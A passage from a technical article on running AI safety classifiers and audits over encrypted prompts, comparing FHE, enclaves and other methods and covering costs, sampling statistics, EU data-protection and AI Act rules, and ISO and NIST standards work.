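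Breaking CKKS or TFHE means solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers have studied for two decades. Buban and colleagues instead base their method's security on a "large combinatorial space", meaning that there are too many possible scramblings to try. That is a much weaker argument. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces.

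A language model's vocabulary has similar patterns. If the same secret scrambling applies to every prompt, an attacker can collect many prompts and look for them. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that repeated text can expose the reused transformations in a related defence, which scrambles the keys and values a model stores. The paper doesn't attack Equivariant Encryption itself, but its result is a good reason not to treat Equivariant Encryption as equivalent to homomorphic encryption.

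### The options side by side

| Method | Where the prompt is readable | What has to hold | Slowdown | Who can act on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, user holds the key | User's device | Learning with errors is hard, and the user encrypts honestly | About 4,000 times the GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model | The user, or the server through an encrypted gate |
| Enclave | User's device and the enclave | The chip, the enclave's software and the machine's physical security | Negligible for large models | Anyone the program allows |
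| On-device filter | User's device | The user leaves the filter alone | None from encryption, but the device limits the model's size | The app on the device |
| MPC between servers | User's device | The servers don't collude | Grows with the number of rounds and network delay | Anyone the servers agree on |
| EncFormer | User's device | The user's device follows the protocol | About 30,000 times for BERT-Base | The user |
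| Equivariant Encryption | User's device | Nobody can work out the scrambling | Almost none, according to its designers | The user |

The two large slowdowns aren't directly comparable because the FHE figure is a rough estimate of GPU time on recent hardware, while EncFormer's compares waiting times for a much smaller model. The table also covers only the safety check. A chatbot that needs plaintext still exposes the prompt to its provider, unless it runs in an enclave too.

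FHE's supporters argue that every faster option requires users to trust something that has already failed somewhere. De Poorter points out that a provider's promise not to look at data can't prevent a breach, a takeover or a change in terms. The attacks on Phala and NEAR AI support this argument. An intruder who ran the same malicious code on an FHE server would find only ciphertexts, as would an operator with a TEE.fail circuit board. FHE also doesn't rely on a second company's promise not to collude.

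Cost is the first argument against FHE, but even if hardware were cheaper, a provider would sometimes need to know what its classifier found. For example, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because the law requires it to report apparent cases. An enclave's designers can make an exception for such images. If only the user can decrypt the verdict, the provider doesn't know it has something to report. An enclave is therefore the better choice today for live filtering by the company that runs the chatbot, despite its record.

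A vendor could also combine the two methods by running its FHE classifier inside an enclave. Attestation would then show which classifier the vendor used, and anyone who broke into the enclave would still need the secret key to read a prompt. This setup would have the full overhead of FHE, and a forged attestation report could still hide a switch to another classifier.

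## When an encrypted audit or compliance check is realistic

An encrypted classifier that is too slow for live chat may still be fast enough for an audit. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the computation can run overnight, and a sample of the prompts is often enough. The auditor knows the questions in advance and can build a small program for them. Someone, such as the company that owns the logs, also usually has a legitimate reason to hold the secret key. Apple and Microsoft already use homomorphic encryption for lookups where the questions are known in advance and the key has a legitimate holder.

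### Lookups already in use

Enhanced Visual Search lets iPhone users search their photos for landmarks. Apple describes how a phone identifies a landmark without showing Apple the photo:

1. A model on the phone finds a part of the photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, with each number rounded to 8 bits.
2. The phone compares the embedding with a stored list of cluster centres to decide which section, or shard, of Apple's database to search.
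3. It encrypts the embedding with BFV and sends it, along with the shard's number, through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
4. Apple's server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that shard and returns encrypted scores.
5. The phone decrypts the scores, and a small model on the phone picks the best match.

The server can read the shard's number, which could hint at what the photo shows, so phones send fake queries with the real ones. Apple limits the remaining leak with differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. With Apple's setting of *ε* = 0.8, one user's photos can change the probability of anything the server sees by a factor of at most *e*^0.8, or about 2.2, apart from rare exceptions.

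*Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) reports more than 25,000 queries per second on a database of 3.2 million entries, assuming 10,000 processor cores. Each query takes about 0.4 seconds of one core's time, including the overhead of the fake queries. Tiptoe, an earlier system without this sharding and noise, handles 909 queries per second on the same number of cores, or 11 seconds of one core's time per query. Apple's system sends 0.56 megabytes per query, compared with Tiptoe's 17.4.

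Evaluation keys make up most of each request. The phone sends them every time so that they don't become a lasting pseudonym. This works only because the keys are far smaller than Bel-0's.

Apple uses similar lookups to identify callers and, when a parent has restricted a child's phone, to check whether a web address leads to adult content. Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust* offers the same tools to outside developers.

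Microsoft's Edge browser checks saved passwords against a list of stolen ones. According to Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, the browser and the server first scramble the username and password with a function that only the server knows, so that users can't test guesses against the list on their own machines. The browser encrypts the scrambled value, the server looks for a match, and the browser decrypts the answer, "true" or "false". The browser also sends two bytes derived from the username, which divide 4 billion stolen credentials into 65,536 groups of about 60,000, so the server searches only one group.

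All these services are feasible because each request is small, the server does little computation on it, and the server can skip most of the database. The key holder also wants a correct answer. For example, nobody gains by falsifying a check of their own passwords. The parental filter is an exception because a child may want a different answer, but the phone enforces the parent's settings.

### A vendor checks a bank's stored prompts

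In the earlier example, a bank sent its employees' prompts to a security vendor before they reached a chatbot. Checking the prompts in a nightly batch is easier. The bank encrypts the day's prompts under its own key, the vendor returns an encrypted score for each, and the bank's compliance staff decrypt the scores and read the most suspicious prompts.

The cost depends mainly on the classifier. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, or about 235 prompts a day. Bel-0 takes up to five seconds on eight B200s, or about 17,000 prompts a day. A small network such as Google's fraud detector takes two seconds on one processor thread. The table is based on the assumptions that a safety classifier takes as long as these models, and that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and a B200 for $5. Rental prices vary, and the costs change in proportion.

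| Classifier | Needed for 10,000 prompts a day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues' software | 43 H100s | About $3,100 |
| 8 billion parameters, Bel-0 | 8 B200s for 14 hours | About $560 |
| Small network on an embedding | One processor thread for 5.6 hours | Under $1 |

The small network is the obvious choice if it is accurate enough, since the bank can compute the embeddings itself.

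Prompt length is also a problem for the larger classifiers. A bank employee who pastes in a contract sends far more than 128 tokens. The bank could cut a 1,280-token prompt into ten pieces, but checking them would take ten times as much computation as checking a single 128-token prompt, and the classifier could miss a request that only makes sense as a whole.

One advantage of an audit over a live filter is that the classifier can also check the chatbot's answers without making anyone wait, because the stored log already contains them.

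It is simpler for the bank to keep its logs under ordinary encryption and convert each day's prompts to FHE form just before the check, which produces about five gigabytes to send. Storing six months of logs in FHE form would take about 900 gigabytes, at Bel-0's half a megabyte per encrypted prompt.

The bank may not need this arrangement, because it can already read the prompts and could run a public classifier such as Llama Guard itself at a tiny fraction of the cost. Encryption is worthwhile only if the vendor's classifier is clearly better and the vendor won't hand it over. Kun notes that strict rules on sharing data make banks and hospitals especially cautious, so they are the most likely customers.

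### An auditor counts violations in a sample

Suppose an AI company states that fewer than 1% of its users' prompts break its rules on weapons. An outside auditor wants to test this claim with its own classifier. The auditor keeps the classifier secret so that the company can't tune its figures to it, and the company doesn't want the auditor to read users' prompts.

If the company alone held the key, it could decrypt the result and report any number it liked. The company and the auditor should therefore split the key. The company encrypts a random sample under the joint key, the auditor runs its classifier and adds up the encrypted verdicts, and both help decrypt the total. With CKKS, each verdict has a small error. If that error is at most 0.001, the total for 1,500 prompts is off by at most 1.5.

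A dishonest auditor could run a different program to learn something else about the prompts. But if the parties decrypt only one whole number between 0 and 1,500, the auditor learns less than 11 bits of information. That is too little to reconstruct even a short prompt, but enough to answer one specific question, such as whether a particular journalist's name appears in the sample. The company should refuse to decrypt further totals for overlapping samples, because subtracting one total from another could reveal the verdict on a single prompt.

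The sample size depends on the precision the auditor wants. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

prompts. For a true rate of 1%, this gives the following sizes, with times and costs for the same hardware and prices as before:

| Goal | Prompts | One H100 | Eight B200s | Cost on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 percentage points | 1,520 | 6.5 days | 2.1 hours | $85 |
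| Within 0.2 points | 9,500 | 40 days | 13 hours | $530 |
| Within 0.1 points | 38,000 | 161 days | 53 hours | $2,100 |

A smaller sample is sometimes enough. If a perfect classifier finds no violations among 299 prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. The auditor needs the same number of prompts whether the company handles a million a day or a billion, so even today's encrypted classifiers are fast enough for this kind of audit.

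Real classifiers need larger samples because they make mistakes. In the tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of ordinary requests. If 1% of prompts break the rules, it would flag about 0.6% of all prompts correctly and 1.4% wrongly. The total would be 2%, twice the true rate. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − 0.014) / (0.61 − 0.014).

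But the correction also magnifies the sampling error, so getting within half a percentage point takes about 8,500 prompts instead of 1,520. Running those 8,500 prompts takes about 12 hours on the eight B200s.

The error rates are uncertain too. Min and colleagues measured the 1.4% on only 805 ordinary requests, so it has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. After the correction, this alone could shift the estimate by 1.3 points, more than the rate the auditor is trying to measure. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 53,000 harmless test prompts. The auditor can run most of these without encryption, since encrypted and unencrypted verdicts agree on 99.7% of prompts, but if the remaining 0.3% all erred in the same direction, they would shift the estimate by half a point. An encrypted count is therefore more useful for comparing one month with the next, because errors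 that stay the same cancel out.

The greater danger is that the company chooses what to encrypt. It could replace every violation in the sample with a harmless prompt, and the auditor, who sees only ciphertexts, wouldn't notice. To make this harder, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in its log before the auditor picks entries at random. An independent person could then read some of the sampled entries and check them against the fingerprints and the ciphertexts. If the company had replaced 15 of 1,500 prompts, checking 100 would have about a 65% chance of exposing it, and checking 270 about a 95% chance. However, someone would have to read 270 users' prompts to reach 95%, and the check can't detect violations that the company left out of its log from the start.

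The post *FHE for Open Model Audits* proposes that a regulator own and approve the data for encrypted tests of AI models, and that an evaluator issue legally required certificates. It also warns that some companies would rather pay a fine than comply.

### Matching prompts against a confidential list

A government agency may have a list of methods for making dangerous pathogens that it can't publish. An AI company wants to know whether its users are asking about these methods, but won't give the agency its users' prompts. The company turns its stored prompts into embeddings and encrypts them under its own key. The agency compares the encrypted embeddings with its list and returns encrypted results. The company decrypts the results and reads the prompts that matched.

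An encrypted audit or compliance check is the case most like the lookups already in use. Rishi and Mughees' speed test used MS MARCO, a collection of text passages, so it is a reasonable guide to searching prompts. At 0.4 core-seconds per prompt, a single core would need little more than an hour to check 10,000 prompts. An audit could also search the whole list to avoid revealing any shard numbers. At Tiptoe's 11 core-seconds per query, a 16-core server would need about two hours for 10,000 prompts, and searching a list with far fewer than 3.2 million entries should take less time.

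The main weakness is that the company can learn the list from the answers. Exact similarity scores would reveal an entry, just as exact scores reveal a linear classifier's weights. The agency should therefore limit the number of queries and return only "match" or "no match", which requires an encrypted comparison. Microsoft's secret scrambling function would not work with embeddings, because it destroys the similarity between related texts. It would work for exact phrases, but users can evade a match by changing a word.

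The agency could also add unrelated entries to its list, such as a politician's name. The company would probably notice, since it alone sees the matches and can read the matching prompts.

### Whether encrypted prompts are personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about identifiable people. A bank that holds the key can read its employees' prompts, so the encrypted copies are still personal data for the bank. It is less clear whether they are personal data for the vendor.

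In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded survey responses without the key that linked the codes to people. According to the law firm William Fry, the EU's highest court found that such coding can, depending on the circumstances, keep others from identifying those people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, takes a similar approach in draft guidelines from July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A vendor with FHE ciphertexts has a stronger argument than Deloitte did, because Deloitte could read the answers.

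But the vendor can't rely on this yet. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October. The European Commission also proposed adding to the GDPR a test that depends on who holds the data. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in February. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council's compromise text of 21 May deletes the test.

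The EDPB has been stricter about blockchains, where encrypted data may stay public forever. National Law Review summarises the EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines as treating encrypted data as personal data. According to PPC Land, the final version from July 2026 warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail to protect data that is kept indefinitely. A vendor can avoid much of this risk by deleting the ciphertexts after each check. Until the rules are settled, the bank and the vendor should assume that the GDPR covers the ciphertexts and sign the usual data processing contract.

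### Logging and audit duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, and authorities can demand access to them. An office chatbot may become high-risk if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, but employee use alone doesn't make it high-risk. The Commission proposed a package that would delay the high-risk duties, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package on 7 May 2026.

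Encrypted checks can fit these rules if the company keeps the key for as long as it keeps the logs, because a log that only individual users can decrypt would be useless to an authority. Using FHE to check logs is the company's choice. The Act doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor to classify their stored prompts, and it doesn't treat an encrypted verdict as proof of compliance.

### Standards at ISO and NIST

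An auditor who wants to cite a recognised standard for FHE has little to choose from. ISO (2019), the international standards body's published standard on homomorphic encryption, covers only two older methods, exponential ElGamal and Paillier. Both can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them together. A new series, ISO/IEC 28033, covers the schemes that an encrypted classifier would use. ISO and DIN's *Information security* (2026) list its parts at these stages in mid-2026:

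| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General concepts and security models | Draft |
| 2 | BFV and the related scheme BGV | Draft, voting closed |
| 3 | CKKS | Final draft |
| 4 | Table lookups, as in TFHE | Final draft, in the approval phase |

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, last updated in October 2026, describes work towards possible recommendations. NIST has invited researchers to submit designs that split keys among several parties, with a category for FHE. It had listed five teams in that category, including Zama's and Tulva's, but had not set a deadline for full submissions. After those arrive, NIST plans to publish a report on the designs, which may recommend further steps.

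Both efforts leave out verification, which is what an auditor most needs. Part 1 of the ISO series excludes checking that the server computed the function correctly. In *FHE category (S5) in the Threshold Call*, Brandao (2025) told NIST's entrants that they may assume honestly produced input ciphertexts and need not include verifiable FHE. An auditor could follow all of these documents and still receive a falsified sample or the output of the wrong classifier.

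### When to choose FHE

The checklist in *FHE for Open Model Audits* includes two blunt questions, whether FHE is really necessary and whether it is realistic. For a safety audit, they come down to the following:

1. **Could the prompts' owner run the classifier?** If the classifier is public, or its maker is willing to share it, the owner should run it on plaintext.
2. **Would both sides accept an enclave?** An enclave can keep the prompts from the vendor and the classifier from the bank at far lower cost, provided they trust the hardware and the software in it.
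3. **Can a suitable party hold the key?** That may be the prompts' owner or a group with shares. If the only acceptable holder is a user with something to hide, an audit won't work.
4. **Is the task small enough?** Lookups and small networks are feasible for whole logs, and 8-billion-parameter classifiers for samples of a few thousand short prompts.
5. **Does anyone involved gain from a false result?** If so, the audit needs further checks on the sample, the program and the decryption.

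The last question matters most when the verdict will be used as evidence, for instance to fine a company or dismiss an employee. An encrypted verdict shows only that some program produced a number from some ciphertext. To use it against someone, the auditor must also show that the ciphertext contained the real prompt, that the agreed classifier ran, and that the key holder reported the decrypted result truthfully.

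If the prompt's owner can disclose it, it is simplest to use the encrypted verdict only to find the prompt. The auditor can then rerun the classifier on the plaintext in front of both sides, and a person can read the prompt and judge whether it broke the rules. If nobody may disclose the prompt, the auditor needs proofs of all three facts, and for now proving the computation is feasible only for a small classifier.
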